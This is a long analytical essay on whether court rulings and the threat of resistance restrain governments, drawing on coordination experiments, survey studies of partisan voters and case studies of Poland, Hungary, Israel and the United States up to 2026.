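The experiment mainly tested whether the threat of overthrow makes privileged people behave better. In some groups, a new lottery reassigned the ranks if all three pairs failed to agree in the same round. In some, players could also give part of their winnings to their partner, which gave those at the top a way to keep those at the bottom content.

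High-ranked players gave hardly more when they could be overthrown, an average of 2.06 tokens against 1.99 when they could not. Of the fifteen groups in which both gifts and overthrows were possible, only one avoided an overthrow altogether. Six had none in the second half of the game, and there the high-ranked players gave more than in the other nine groups (2.5 tokens against 1.4) and also earned more (5.01 per round against 3.31). They had already been more generous before they reached the top, so overthrows improved matters by eventually putting generous people in charge, not by teaching them from their predecessors' mistakes.

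This is awkward for Weingast's theory, in which a ruler holds back because he foresees resistance. The Bonn players had less to guide them than a ruler who faces a written constitution, since they had no indication of how much sharing would be enough. Each gift also went to one anonymous partner, so a high-ranked player could hope that the others would do the appeasing. Cason and Mui's rulers stopped attacking both citizens, but only after several of them had tried it and lost. People in both experiments seem to have responded more to defeats they had suffered than to those they could have predicted. If real rulers are similar, a court's first rulings against a government may need the support of actual protests before later rulings can work without them.

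Despite the earlier version's title, the participants never saw a written right to resist. Almost a fifth of today's constitutions contain such a right. The published version, *Does the Threat of Overthrow Discipline the Elites?* (Chatziathanasiou, Hippel and Kurschilgen, 2022), presents the experiment as a test of the threat of revolution.

### Students and small stakes

Most of Cason and Mui's participants earned between 25 and 40 US dollars, or 30 and 60 Australian dollars, over about 50 rounds. A failed challenge therefore cost something like ten cents, and nobody risked prison, so we cannot use the experiments, including the figure of 58 per cent for citizens who could talk freely, to predict what share of a population would resist a real government.

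The experiments may overstate or understate how much people resist real rulers. Resisting risked little in the laboratory, which probably made people look more principled than they are. But the players were also strangers without unions, churches or parties, and the neutral wording gave them no reason to feel ashamed of taking the bribe, so resistance could be higher outside the laboratory. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui 2015) addressed the common worry that political groups behave differently from individuals. It replaced every player with a group that decided together, and found the same rates of resistance and of divide and conquer.

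Differences in resistance between versions of the experiment are more trustworthy than the level of resistance in any one version. When hidden labels more than double beneficiaries' resistance among similar students playing for similar money, the labels are the likely cause. Historians can rarely identify a cause of a revolution with as much confidence. The experiments don't show whether the same change would matter as much to people who feared for their jobs or their lives.

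### An experiment with a judge in it

None of these experiments includes a neutral third party who publicly announces that the ruler has transgressed. The spinner in McAdams and Nadler's earlier study was neutral and public, but that game had no ruler. The law they tested was an existing rule rather than a verdict on what someone had just done.

A direct test would add a fourth player to Cason and Mui's game, a judge who receives a fixed fee and has no stake in the outcome. Citizens would sometimes lose money through bad luck and have only a rough idea of whether the ruler took it. The judge would see better evidence and give a finding on whether the ruler was responsible. In one version, each citizen would receive the finding privately, without knowing whether the other had received it. In another, both would see it on a shared screen. The finding would be the same in both versions, so any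 difference in resistance would come from common knowledge. A third version would show a coin toss on the shared screen, to measure how much a meaningless signal affects resistance.

The ruler should have a chance to return the money after the finding and before the citizens choose, because the theory is about whether rulers obey as well as whether citizens protest. The experimenters should also pay each citizen for correctly guessing what the other will do, to show whether the finding changed their expectations. A challenge should cost 3 instead of 1, because at 1 the two citizens already defeat most attacks on both of them, and a judge could add little.

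The focal point theory predicts that a public finding will increase resistance when the ruler has attacked both citizens, but will have almost no effect on a beneficiary who will never meet the victim again. If such beneficiaries did resist more, they would probably be responding to the judge's authority or to their own consciences, which would support theories that explain obedience by legitimacy. In repeated play, the experimenters could compare a judge who hears both citizens' complaints with one who hears only A's. Hadfield and Weingast's argument implies that B would defend the first judge's findings and ignore the second's.

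To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in joint resistance from 10 to 25 per cent, the experiment would need about 100 separate groups in each version, or 400 people including the judges.

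## Divided publics and courts seen as partisan, 2015–2025

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which decides whether laws are constitutional, ruled against the government several times in 2015 and 2016, but the government ignored the rulings. The dispute was in the news for months, so few Poles can have missed it. Yet the public never united behind the court, and within about a year the government controlled it.

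The right-wing party Law and Justice (PiS) had won the October 2015 election with 37 per cent of the vote, which gave it a majority of seats. The previous government had appointed all fifteen of the Tribunal's judges, and the Tribunal had blocked important PiS laws when the party last governed, from 2005 to 2007. As Versteeg recounts, the outgoing government acted improperly first, by passing a law that let it fill five seats due to fall vacant in 2015, although two would become vacant only after it had left office. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of PiS, refused to swear in any of the five. The new parliament then elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore them in during the night.

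In December 2015 the Tribunal ruled against both sides, holding that the old parliament could fill three of the seats and the new one two. The government delayed publishing the rulings in the official gazette, which Polish law requires before a ruling takes effect. The Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, admitted the two PiS judges with a valid claim and kept out the other three, leaving twelve working judges. Parliament responded with a law requiring at least thirteen judges to hear a case and two-thirds of them to agree.

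The Tribunal struck down that law in March 2016. It did not follow the new rules, because it was deciding whether they were valid. The government said that twelve judges could not give a valid ruling and refused to publish this one. The same happened with another law in August. When Rzepliński's term ended in December, his successor admitted the three disputed judges, and the PiS appointees then voted consistently for the government.

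Most of the protesters already opposed PiS. A new movement, the Committee for the Defence of Democracy, organised marches with the support of opposition parties, and members of a small left-wing party projected the text of the March ruling onto the prime minister's offices. The largest march took place in May 2016. Warsaw's city hall, run by an opposition party, estimated the crowd at 240,000, while the police, who answered to the government, estimated it at 45,000. PiS supporters had held their own march the previous December, the day after one of the committee's. Anyone following the news could see that Poles were divided over the government.

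Most PiS voters stayed away from the committee's marches. They liked what the party was doing in power, including a generous new child benefit, and its support rose to 47 per cent in some polls. They also had reason to see the Tribunal as the opposition's court and to give little weight to its rulings against the government. The Tribunal had given PiS two of the five seats, which a purely partisan court would hardly have done. But by then the previous government's attempt to take those seats had made the dispute look like a fight between parties.

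The government also had a legal argument about the number of judges, and most people could not evaluate it. Poles heard two contradictory official statements, so the Tribunal's rulings did not stand out in the way McAdams's theory requires.

Protest achieved more in July 2017, when three bills on the courts, rather than a court ruling, drew crowds of opponents in many cities. One bill would have let the government replace most of the Supreme Court. Duda vetoed two of the three, though he signed revised versions in December.

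Hungary's government gave its constitutional court less opportunity to object. The court had been strong, striking down about a third of the laws it reviewed between 1990 and 1995. In 2010 the Fidesz party won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution. Fidesz gave itself the power to nominate judges without the opposition's agreement, enlarged the court and removed many financial matters from its jurisdiction. It also abolished a rule letting any citizen challenge a law without being personally affected. Fidesz made most of these changes through constitutional amendments and then a new constitution, so citizens waiting for judges to announce that the government had broken the constitution would not have heard such an announcement.

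### Voters who forgive their own side

Some PiS voters may have disliked what the government did to the Tribunal and still preferred it to the opposition. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, built a theory on this kind of choice. They call democracy self-enforcing when politicians expect that undemocratic behaviour would make enough of their own supporters vote for somebody else. In their model every voter would rather have a candidate who respects democratic rules, but weighs this against policy. A voter whose ideal policy is *x* gets the following from a candidate who offers policy *y*:

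−α(*x* − *y*)² − δ*M*

α is the importance of policy to the voter and δ the importance of democratic rules. *M* is 1 if the candidate would break those rules and 0 if not.

Suppose that policies run from 0 on the left to 10 on the right, with voters spread evenly between them, and that α is 1 and δ is 4. Candidates at 4 and 6 split the vote equally if both respect the rules. If the candidate at 6 would break them, everyone between 5 and 6 switches to the other candidate, and the rule-breaker loses 10 per cent of all voters. If the candidates are instead at 1 and 9, only the voters between 5 and 5.25 switch, and the loss falls to 2.5 per cent. The voters care about democracy as much as before, but the alternative candidate is now much worse for most of them. The loss would be smaller still in a polarised country, where few voters are near the middle.

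These voters have no coordination problem for a court to solve, because they know what their candidate has done and still choose him in a secret ballot. They resemble the beneficiary in a single round of Weingast's game, who acquiesces whether or not the victim resists.

Graham and Svolik tested the theory by asking a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates with randomly assigned parties and policies. Some candidates also took a position that violated free elections, civil liberties or checks and balances. The Monkey Cage's *When Trump stretches democratic norms do voters care* (2018) explains that this position was the only systematic difference between the experimental and control groups, so any fall in the candidate's vote measures how severely voters punished it.

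Undemocratic candidates lost about 11.7 per cent of the vote. In the pairings most like real elections, where the candidates came from different parties and held their parties' typical policies, the loss was only about 3.5 points. That would defeat a politician who had expected 53 per cent of the vote, but not one who had expected 55 per cent. Only 13.1 per cent of respondents were willing to vote for the other party's candidate when their own party's candidate violated democratic principles. Voters who saw little difference between the candidates' policies punished violations at four times the rate of those who strongly favoured one side. Republicans and Democrats were about equally lenient towards their own party.

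Most respondents could tell democratic practices from undemocratic ones, so ignorance doesn't explain this leniency. They punished candidates more for extramarital affairs or underpaid taxes than for violating democratic principles. A court that only informed such voters of a violation would often be telling them something they already knew.

Graham and Svolik found a similar pattern in a real election. On the eve of Montana's 2017 special election for the US House of Representatives, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare how postal and election-day votes shifted in each precinct. Only politically moderate precincts punished Gianforte by voting across party lines, and he won. Voters may have been reacting to the violence rather than to what it implied about press freedom, but in either case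 strong partisans overlooked the assault.

The opposition can also lose support by fighting back. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) models a public that does not oppose democracy but tolerates norm-breaking and dislikes confrontation. If a leader packs a court and the opposition protests, these people may see the quarrel as the problem and blame the protesters. Such a public can allow norm-breaking to persist even when the defenders of democracy would win a direct contest. A court that repeatedly rules against a government could lose support in the same way, since each ruling prolongs the quarrel.

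### Experiments in which a court rules first

None of the imaginary candidates in Graham and Svolik's experiment had defied a court. In their book *The Efficacy of Judicial Review* (2025), the political scientists Amanda Driscoll, Jay Krehbiel and Michael Nelson studied what a court's judgment adds. They describe the work in an interview with Grossmann, *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?* (2025). In 2021 they ran survey experiments in the United States and Germany, whose courts had a reputation for independence, and in Poland and Hungary, whose courts did not. The pandemic had given all four governments similar reasons to stretch the law, so the researchers could present nearly the same story in each country.

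*Public Support for the Rule of Law*, by Nelson and Krehbiel, summarises an experiment in which a nationally representative sample in each country read about a lockdown of doubtful legality that somebody had challenged in the highest court. Some respondents read that the court had approved the lockdown, and others that the court had struck it down but the government had gone ahead anyway. Another story concerned a vaccine that the executive wanted to release before it had passed the legally required checks. The researchers compared how far the groups accepted the policy and separately measured each person's commitment to the rule of law.

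Americans and Germans were less willing to accept a policy that went ahead in defiance of a court ruling. Nelson calls the effect small to moderate. It depended on people's commitment to the rule of law, and Americans with little commitment did not react. In Poland and Hungary, the ruling made no difference in any of four experiments, even among people who scored highest on commitment to the rule of law.

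Court approval did not make people more willing to accept a policy in any of the four countries, although Nelson and Krehbiel had expected it to. This is reassuring in one respect, because it suggests that a ruler who captures a court removes an opponent but gains little public support from the court's approval. The result also helps to interpret the lockdown experiment, which compared defiance with approval. If approval adds nothing, the difference between the two must come from the ruling against the government. When the researchers tested a similar story in which a legislature objected instead of a court, the public did not respond in the same way.

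They conclude that a court can make defiance politically damaging only if the public believes the court is independent and enough citizens value the rule of law. Penn State's *Professor's new book examines public perceptions of independent courts* quotes Nelson as saying that courts are "not these superheroes". Differences among individual Americans are good evidence that citizens' regard for the rule of law matters. The evidence that perceived independence matters is weaker, since it rests largely on a comparison between two pairs of countries that also differ in their parties, media and experience of democracy.

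It is also unclear why a ruling against the government should count for less when the court lacks independence. Suppose a court favours the government so strongly that it rules against only one in ten of the government's unlawful acts and one in a hundred of its lawful ones. A citizen who thought an act 30 per cent likely to be unlawful should raise that estimate to 81 per cent after learning that this court had ruled against it. Polish and Hungarian respondents did not react this way. Perhaps they found the story hard to believe, or had stopped treating their court's judgments as evidence about the law.

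The experiments also test only one of the two ways a ruling might work. Respondents read about the ruling on their own and gave their personal opinions, so the answers show whether a ruling persuades people that the government has done wrong, which is the alarm in Law's theory. They do not show whether a ruling leads people to expect that others will act. A court may not need the public's trust to create that expectation.

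In October 2020 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, by then under PiS control, ruled that abortion on the grounds of severe foetal defects was unconstitutional. A group consisting mostly of PiS members of parliament had requested the ruling. The police estimated that 430,000 people protested on a single day at more than 400 gatherings, and the government then waited three months before publishing the ruling. Many of the protesters despised the Tribunal, but its judgment still prompted them to act, in this case against the judgment itself. The ruling removed a legal ground for abortion for women of every political affiliation, whereas the rulings of 2015 and 2016 had mostly been about who would sit on the Tribunal.

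### Does party loyalty cancel the effect?

Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson varied the party of the executive who broke the law and the party of the person who took the case to court. Neither change undid the effect of the ruling. This need not contradict Graham and Svolik, because the two teams asked people to do different things. A Republican who reads that a Republican president has defied a court can disapprove of the policy without giving anything up. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, punishing a Republican candidate often meant electing a Democrat. A ruling could therefore change what partisans think of a policy without changing their votes, and resistance usually requires even more of people than voting does.

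Other experiments, including some by members of the same team, found more partisanship. Driscoll and Nelson's *The Costs of Court Curbing* reports some evidence that Americans punish politicians for attacking courts. The penalty was largest among people who thought highly of the court, and sharing a party with the politician could reduce it. In a separate experiment by Driscoll and Nelson, respondents objected more to stripping power from a court than from a government agency, but this difference faded when their own party made the proposal.

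An executive may even gain support by confronting a court. In *Executives Strike Back*, Montgomery, Rogol and Fleming had Americans read about an executive of their own party who took offence at recent Supreme Court decisions and threatened to ignore future ones. Their support for the executive went up. The executive threatened the Court in general and did not defy one clear ruling, so this finding doesn't directly contradict the results on lockdowns and vaccines. But governments that intend to defy a court usually attack it first, and they choose how to describe the case to their supporters.

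The government's explanation for disobeying a court seems to matter less. *Evaluating Excuses*, by Driscoll, Krehbiel and colleagues, reports an experiment in Germany in which people were more sympathetic to officials who said they lacked the resources to comply than to those who objected on principle. The difference was small, and blaming the pandemic did not help.

### The fifteen supporters who decide the outcome

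The researchers ran a new survey in the United States a few weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, while the book was in its final stages. Ignoring a court did not reduce his support among Democrats, who already opposed his policies so strongly that their support could not fall further. Any loss of support had to come from Republicans, and Nelson told Grossmann that not many of them became upset when Trump challenged the rule of law.

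Suppose that 60 of 100 citizens must resist to defeat a transgression, and that 45 of them oppose the ruler and will resist whatever a court decides. The ruling then makes a difference only if it persuades at least 15 of the ruler's 55 supporters, or 27 per cent, to resist. Making the 45 opponents angrier, or covering the ruling more in newspapers that only they read, would not affect the outcome.

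The 15 supporters also have a coordination problem among themselves. A supporter who breaks with the ruler may lose friends or a career in the party, and achieves nothing if only five others follow. Each therefore needs to believe that about 14 others will do the same. Even if the whole country knows about the ruling, that helps little if the ruler's supporters expect other supporters to ignore it. Opponents who celebrate in the streets could even make the problem worse, because the ruling may then look like a victory for their side.

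Whether 15 supporters would switch sides depends greatly on the question they are asked. In a June 2025 poll reported in States United's *Americans Continue to Agree*, 68 per cent of Republicans agreed that Trump should respect the Supreme Court's rulings. But *Public Opinion Won't Protect the Courts* (O'Donohue 2025) cites a survey in which 76 per cent of Republicans agreed that Trump should keep deporting people despite a court order to stop, so at most 24 per cent sided with the court. The table applies these shares, and Graham and Svolik's figure for voters who would desert their party's candidate, to the 55 supporters.

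| What supporters would do | Share | Out of 55 | Total with the 45 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that the president should respect the Supreme Court | 68% | 37 | 82 |
| Side with a court order against deportations | at most 24% | 13 | 58 |
| Vote against their own party over a violation | 13% | 7 | 52 |

Only the first row reaches 60, and it is also the least demanding. None of these figures measures how many people would join a protest or a strike. However, the threshold of 60 is invented, and 52 votes out of 100 are enough to win an election between two candidates. A ruler who still has to win fair elections can therefore lose power when a small share of supporters defects. PiS lost power this way in October 2023, when its vote share fell to about 35 per cent, even though it had controlled the Tribunal for nearly seven years.

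Rulers can also choose the issue on which they fight a court. O'Donohue describes a strategy he calls "court-baiting", in which a leader adopts a popular policy that is probably illegal, waits for the judges to block it and then accuses them of defying the people. He gives examples from Mexico and Turkey and thinks the Trump administration did the same with immigration, the president's most popular issue. In El Salvador, 83 per cent of people said in 2018 that a president would not be justified in dissolving the highest court even in very difficult times. Three years later President Nayib Bukele dismissed all the judges of its constitutional chamber, and more than 70 per cent supported him. Dismissing judges is slightly different from dissolving a court, but the size of the gap suggests that the earlier answers were a poor predictor of how people would react to a leader they liked.

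Attitudes to courts may divide along party lines. *Partisan Animosity and America* tracks support for ignoring court decisions that come from the opposing party. That support was about 12 per cent among both Democrats and Republicans until January 2025, when it began to rise among Republicans. Throughout the research for the book, Nelson had found the two parties equally committed to the rule of law, but he told Penn State that more recent, preliminary data pointed to a split. If that split lasts, the condition that made rulings effective in the American experiments will be weakest among the president's supporters, whose reaction matters most.

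### Which judges the ruler's supporters might believe

A ruler's supporters can dismiss judges appointed by the other party more easily than judges the ruler chose. Krehbiel therefore suggested to Grossmann that the US Supreme Court's conservative reputation might help it restrain Trump, who had appointed several of its members, even though that reputation had reduced Democrats' trust in it. Polling by States United is consistent with this, since Republicans were more open to the idea that Trump should obey the Supreme Court than to the idea that he should obey courts in general. The Polish Tribunal of 2016, by contrast, was most credible to people who already opposed the government.

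This puts lower courts at a disadvantage. American news reports often mention which president appointed a district judge, and Nelson thinks this frames the ruling as political from the start. In early 2025 there were also too many rulings for him and his colleagues to track. The administration often claimed to be complying while the plaintiffs said it was not. Germans can look to one court to learn whether the government has broken the constitution, but Americans had to follow dozens of judges and work out which orders were still in force. Nelson expected this confusion to shrink an already modest effect.

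Still, people do not seem to ignore lower courts. Most respondents to the Marquette Law School Poll (2025) thought a president must obey lower courts as well as the Supreme Court. Driscoll said the team's early follow-up experiments had also found the public fairly responsive to lower-court decisions, and that the effect did not seem to depend on the pandemic. But respondents in such experiments read about one clear ruling, so they do not have to find it among all the others.

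Agreement among lawyers might partly offset distrust of individual judges. *American Support for the Rule of Law*, an April 2026 conference paper, describes an experiment that varies the party of an executive who breaks the law and how much legal experts agree that the act was illegal. The experiment is relevant to Poland, where the highest appeal court backed the Tribunal's March 2016 ruling and the government disregarded both.

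O'Donohue trusts organised groups more than public opinion. When the Israeli government announced a plan to curb the courts in 2023, trade unions, technology executives and leading law firms campaigned against it, and military reservists threatened not to serve. He argues that the protests worked because they gave other people the confidence to oppose the prime minister, even though they did not change his mind. One of those people was his own defence minister, who publicly called for the plan to stop. In the example of the 100 citizens, the minister counts as only one of the 15, but the government's other supporters learned more about their own side from seeing him break with it than they could have from another hundred thousand opponents in the streets.

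## Governments that defied or obeyed rulings, 2025–2026

Rulers depend on officials at least as much as on voters, because their orders have no effect unless officials carry them out. The Israeli defence minister who broke with his prime minister in 2023, for example, ran the armed forces. The political scientist Tiberiu Dragu and the economist Mattias Polborn have argued that this dependence can keep a ruler within the law even if the public does nothing. Recent confrontations between courts and governments in Israel, the United States and South Korea provide cases for comparing their account with Weingast's.

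### Officials who watch one another

Dragu and Polborn, in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (2013), describe a ruler who chooses a policy and many officials who each choose how hard to work on it. If the policy is unlawful, an official who works on it may be punished after the ruler falls. Greece prosecuted soldiers and police officers within two years of its return to democracy in 1974. Courts in Chile and Argentina issued hundreds of convictions more than twenty years after the dictatorships ended. Other countries have dismissed such officials or barred them from public jobs.

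Each official's risk depends on what the others do. If they all work hard, the ruler will probably stay in power and protect them. If most of them stall, the ruler is more likely to fall, and the few who worked hard will be in trouble. Each official therefore wants to do roughly what the rest are doing, so this is a coordination game like the one between Weingast's two groups of citizens.

Dragu and Polborn work through an example. An official who puts effort *e* into an unlawful policy receives

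2*e* − *e*²/2 − *T*(*e*/2 + *e*²),

where *T* is the chance of punishment. For a lawful policy *T* is zero, and the official does best with an effort of 2. For an unlawful one, *T* falls as the average effort of all the officials rises. There are then two stable patterns. In one, officials choose an effort of 1.88 and face a 3 per cent chance of punishment. In the other, they choose 0.59 and the chance is 84 per cent. The law and the penalties are the same in both.

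In the example, the ruler's payoff is the officials' average effort minus the distance between the policy and the ruler's favourite policy. Breaking the law gets the ruler that favourite policy but reduces effort from 2 to either 1.88 or 0.59. A ruler who expects officials to keep working hard will therefore give up at most 0.12 on policy to stay within the law, while one who expects them to do much less will give up as much as 1.41. Dragu and Polborn chose these numbers to show that officials' expectations of one another can matter more than the penalties, which leaves open whether they do in any real government.

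The limit that officials defend may also differ from the legal one. Suppose the ruler's favourite policy is 3 and the legal limit is 1.8, but officials stall only when the policy exceeds 2. Obeying the law gives the ruler a payoff of 0.8, choosing 3 gives 0.59, and choosing 2 gives 0.88. The ruler therefore chooses 2, which breaks the law but does not cause officials to stall.

Dragu and Polborn suggest that a well-known law, such as a ban on torture, can help officials predict how other officials will act. A court ruling could do the same when an order's legality is in doubt. Officials should be easier to reach than the public, since there are fewer of them and they have lawyers to tell them about rulings. They can also resist by working slowly, which is safer than marching. If rulings work mainly through officials, they should be most effective when officials are personally liable for ignoring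 them and the ruler seems likely to lose power soon. If rulings work mainly through citizens, their effect should depend more on publicity and on how the ruler's own supporters react.

### Israel's cabinet votes to ignore a ruling

On 5 July 2026 Israel's cabinet voted unanimously not to recognise a Supreme Court ruling. According to Swan (2026), in *Israel faces constitutional crisis as government vows to disobey Supreme Court ruling*, no Israeli government had openly refused to comply with the court before. The ruling concerned the council of the Second Authority for Television and Radio, which regulates commercial broadcasters. The council was considering whether to let a group of technology entrepreneurs buy Channel 13, a frequent critic of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. It was also reviewing the exemptions given to Channel 14, which supports him.

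The government had appointed a new council in March, and journalists' organisations and other groups had challenged the appointments. Bandel (2026), in *How a High Court order on TV regulation escalated*, reports that on 17 June three justices suspended the appointments and told the outgoing council to carry on until the court reached a final decision. Several members of the outgoing council had resigned, leaving it too small to make decisions. The justices wrote of a "heavy suspicion" that the resignations were an attempt to frustrate the court, and excluded those members from the quorum calculation.

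This gave the government a simple legal argument. Communications Minister Shlomo Karhi pointed out that the council loses its powers by law if it has fewer than ten members, The Seventh Eye reported. The cabinet therefore presented its vote as a defence of the law against the judges. The judges, including Alex Stein, whom commentators usually count as a conservative, were unanimous in June, but they were asking a public body to act with fewer members than the statute requires.

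The government's vote could not by itself stop the council from meeting. The government needed officials, broadcasters and investors to treat the council's decisions as worthless. Karhi described the vote as a warning to officials not to rely on the ruling, according to Azulay (2026) in *Constitutional crisis*. Two days later, the justices warned that public servants who acted against court decisions might in some cases lose their personal immunity from civil claims, as Bandel (2026) reported in *High Court warns government*. Each side was trying to change what officials expected to suffer for obeying the other, the calculation that Dragu and Polborn describe.

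President Isaac Herzog called disobedience to the court a red line, and opposition leaders condemned the vote. Former prime minister Ehud Barak called for civil disobedience (Ynet, *Former PM Barak calls for civil disobedience after government defies High Court*, 2026). But Swan's account of the reaction, published the day after the vote, mentions no strike or business shutdown.

### Two earlier confrontations

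Israel's unions and employers had been much quicker to threaten action in March 2025, when the cabinet dismissed Ronen Bar, the head of the domestic security service, Shin Bet. The Supreme Court froze the dismissal the next day. About 200 leading executives then warned that they would call for a shutdown of the economy if the government disobeyed the court, according to Ynet's *Business Forum threatens nationwide shutdown if government defies court order*. Labour leaders threatened an immediate general strike if it did, according to The New Arab's *Israeli labour unions threaten general strike over Shin Bet chief's dismissal*. Demonstrations were already growing in Jerusalem and Tel Aviv.

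These threats come close to the mechanism that Law and others proposed. The unions and executives threatened to strike if the government disobeyed the court, which everyone could observe, rather than if it treated Bar unfairly, which people would have had to judge for themselves. Most Israelis supported the ruling, although Margulies, in *Israeli public divided on government obeying High Court's Shin Bet ruling*, reports that the right opposed it. The government left Bar in his post, and he stepped down in June on a date he had chosen.

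The 2023 protests against the plan to curb the courts were larger, but no ruling set them off. On the night of 26 March, Netanyahu announced that he was dismissing the dissenting defence minister, and huge crowds filled the streets within hours. The next morning the main union federation called a general strike and flights stopped leaving the country's main airport. By evening Netanyahu had suspended the legislation. He later revived part of it, and in July parliament barred judges from striking down government decisions for being extremely unreasonable. The Supreme Court annulled that law by eight votes to seven in January 2024. By then the country was at war, and the government had shelved most of the plan after the Hamas attacks of October 2023, although it has since revived some parts, as Scheer (2026) notes in *Israel government says it will defy Supreme Court ruling on media regulator*.

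A dismissal can evidently draw a crowd as well as a judgment can, if people are already organised and watching for a cue. The June 2026 ruling had several disadvantages as a cue. It was an interim order about a regulator's membership, and the government's objection to it sounded plausible. The cabinet's vote deprived no one of anything on the day it passed, and The Jerusalem Post's *Second Authority Council clash not yet a constitutional crisis* argued that the clash was serious but not yet a constitutional crisis. An election was due within months, so opponents could wait and vote, which was much easier than striking.

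### What happened to the regulator

The council kept working despite the cabinet's decision, and Calcalist reported that it was close to finishing its review of the Channel 13 sale. The Jerusalem Post summarised the Supreme Court's final judgment, issued on 8 September. All three justices cancelled three of the new appointments, one because Netanyahu had broken his conflict-of-interest agreement by helping to appoint a witness from his own criminal trial. They split two to one over whether the rest of the slate must go back to the appointments committee, with Stein dissenting. The outgoing council would stay in office in the meantime.

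Eight days later the council approved the sale. Karhi replied that the government would cancel the council's decisions retroactively and that the buyers were acting at their own risk, according to IsraelInfo's *Второе управление разрешило продать 13 канал фонду Раппопорта*. The buyers were paying about $25 million for control and had agreed to a recovery plan requiring about $100 million over three years. Buyers who expected the government to prevail would be unlikely to accept those terms, but these investors were donating the money to a fund and may have cared more about saving the channel than about the risk of losing the money.

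Much of this fits Dragu and Polborn's account. Gadi Eisenkot, an opposition leader, was ahead in the polls in July, so officials had reason to doubt that Karhi could protect or punish them for long. The attorney general, whose advice civil servants normally follow, had told the court that the appointments were seriously flawed, and the justices had reminded officials that they could be sued. But the ruling did not have to win over reluctant subordinates on the outgoing council. An earlier government had appointed its members, and they may have wanted to approve the sale anyway. Direct instructions to a ministry to block the transfer would have been a harder test.

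The election result is hard to interpret. Netanyahu's coalition had won 64 of the 120 seats in 2022. In the October 2026 election it won 53, the opposition bloc won 48 and two Arab-led groups won 19, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu vs Gadi Eisenkot*. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026 Live Updates* (2026) reports that Eisenkot told the president on 6 December that he had formed a government, which parliament had yet to approve. He was relying on Arab parties and promised another election if he could not broaden his coalition.

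Voters may have punished the government for defying the court, but they also had to consider the attacks of 2023 and the wars that followed. The government was unpopular in any case. The Institute for Liberty and Responsibility's *Public Trust in Government Institutions* (2026) found that 18 per cent of Israelis trusted the government in July, about the same as in June, while 42 per cent trusted the Supreme Court. JPPI (2026), a research institute, found a significant gap in opinion over whether relations between the government and the judiciary were the election's central issue.

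### When nobody is sure whether a rule was broken

The quorum dispute illustrates a problem that Ingham (2025) analyses in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argued in 2018 that democracies survive partly because politicians practise forbearance, meaning they avoid acts that follow the letter of the law but violate its spirit. One of their examples of such an act is the US Senate's refusal in 2016 to consider President Obama's nominee for the Supreme Court. Ingham objects that if an unwritten rule is part of what makes a country democratic, breaking it is itself a step away from democracy and so can't explain that step.

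Ingham therefore defines forbearance differently, as holding back from acts that comply with the rules of democracy but are not commonly known to do so. Such acts of uncertain legitimacy are dangerous because citizens react to them in different ways, and nobody can tell why. People who stay silent may sincerely believe the act was lawful or may forgive their own side anything, while protesters may be defending the rules or merely attacking a government they dislike.

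This could weaken later resistance. Suppose, for example, that group A thinks B is 60 per cent likely to be principled, meaning that B would resist any clear transgression, and that A will join in resistance only if it thinks this chance is at least 50 per cent. The ruler then does something of ambiguous legality. A principled B has an even chance of thinking it lawful and staying quiet, while an unprincipled B is certain to stay quiet. If B stays quiet, A should lower its estimate from 60 to 43 per cent. When the ruler later commits a clear transgression, A will not join in resistance, even if B is principled and ready to act.

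An aspiring autocrat has reason to look for ambiguous acts for this purpose. Israel's cabinet may have found one, since government supporters could accept its argument about the ten-member minimum in good faith. Courts face the same danger. Ordering a regulator to act below its statutory quorum may have been a lawful way to deal with suspicious resignations, but many Israelis could reasonably have doubted that it was. Yet if the justices had held back, anyone wanting to paralyse a regulator would have learned that resignations were enough. Ingham calls this kind of conflict the Democrat's Dilemma and does not think forbearance is always the right response.

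### The United States: thousands of orders and no single test

Donald Trump's administration has rarely announced that it would disobey a court, so disputes are usually about whether it has complied. By the Washington Post's count in July 2025, judges had ruled against the administration in 165 lawsuits, and it faced accusations of defying or frustrating the ruling in 57 of them (35 per cent). The accusations include misleading statements and slow disclosure of evidence as well as refusals to act, and some may be wrong.

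A narrower count by a judge is harder to dismiss. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal district judge in Minnesota and an appointee of George W. Bush, listed 96 court orders that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had violated in 74 cases that month. Most of the orders came from lawsuits by individual immigrants challenging their detention. Disorganisation may partly explain the violations, since ICE was arresting people faster than government lawyers could handle the cases. Neither count shows what share of court orders the administration obeyed, because nobody has a complete list of those it carried out without complaint.

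Few voters could have followed 74 detention cases, so fear of public anger probably did little to restrain ICE in any one of them. Schiltz instead tried to hold the agency's acting director, Todd Lyons, personally responsible. He ordered Lyons to appear in court and explain why he should not be held in contempt over one detainee. ICE released the man, and Schiltz cancelled the hearing. This is only one case, but the agency complied when its head faced a personal penalty, after it had disobeyed many less personal orders.

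American officials have less reason to fear future punishment than the officials in Dragu and Polborn's model. A president can pardon federal crimes, including criminal contempt of court, and can dismiss many of those who refuse to cooperate. In April 2025 a Justice Department lawyer, Erez Reuveni, admitted to a judge that the government had deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador by mistake. The department suspended him and then fired him. His colleagues saw that they could lose their jobs for similar candour, and also that he had been willing to take that risk.

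Even a united Supreme Court can leave unclear what a government must do, as it did in Abrego Garcia's case. On 10 April 2025, with no justice noting a dissent, the Court held that the government had to "facilitate" his release. The government argued that this required very little, and he did not return to the United States until June, when he faced new criminal charges. To judge whether the government was defying the Court, people first had to decide what "facilitate" meant. A clearer word would have been a better focal point, but the justices might not have all agreed to it.

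Most Americans in both parties say that the administration must obey the courts, but Republicans are less likely to say so about the lower courts, where the administration loses most often. In a Pew Research Center survey in April 2025, 95 per cent of Democrats and 82 per cent of Republicans said that the administration would have to stop an action if the Supreme Court ruled it illegal. When the question was about a federal court in general, 91 per cent of Democrats still said so, but only 65 per cent of Republicans did.

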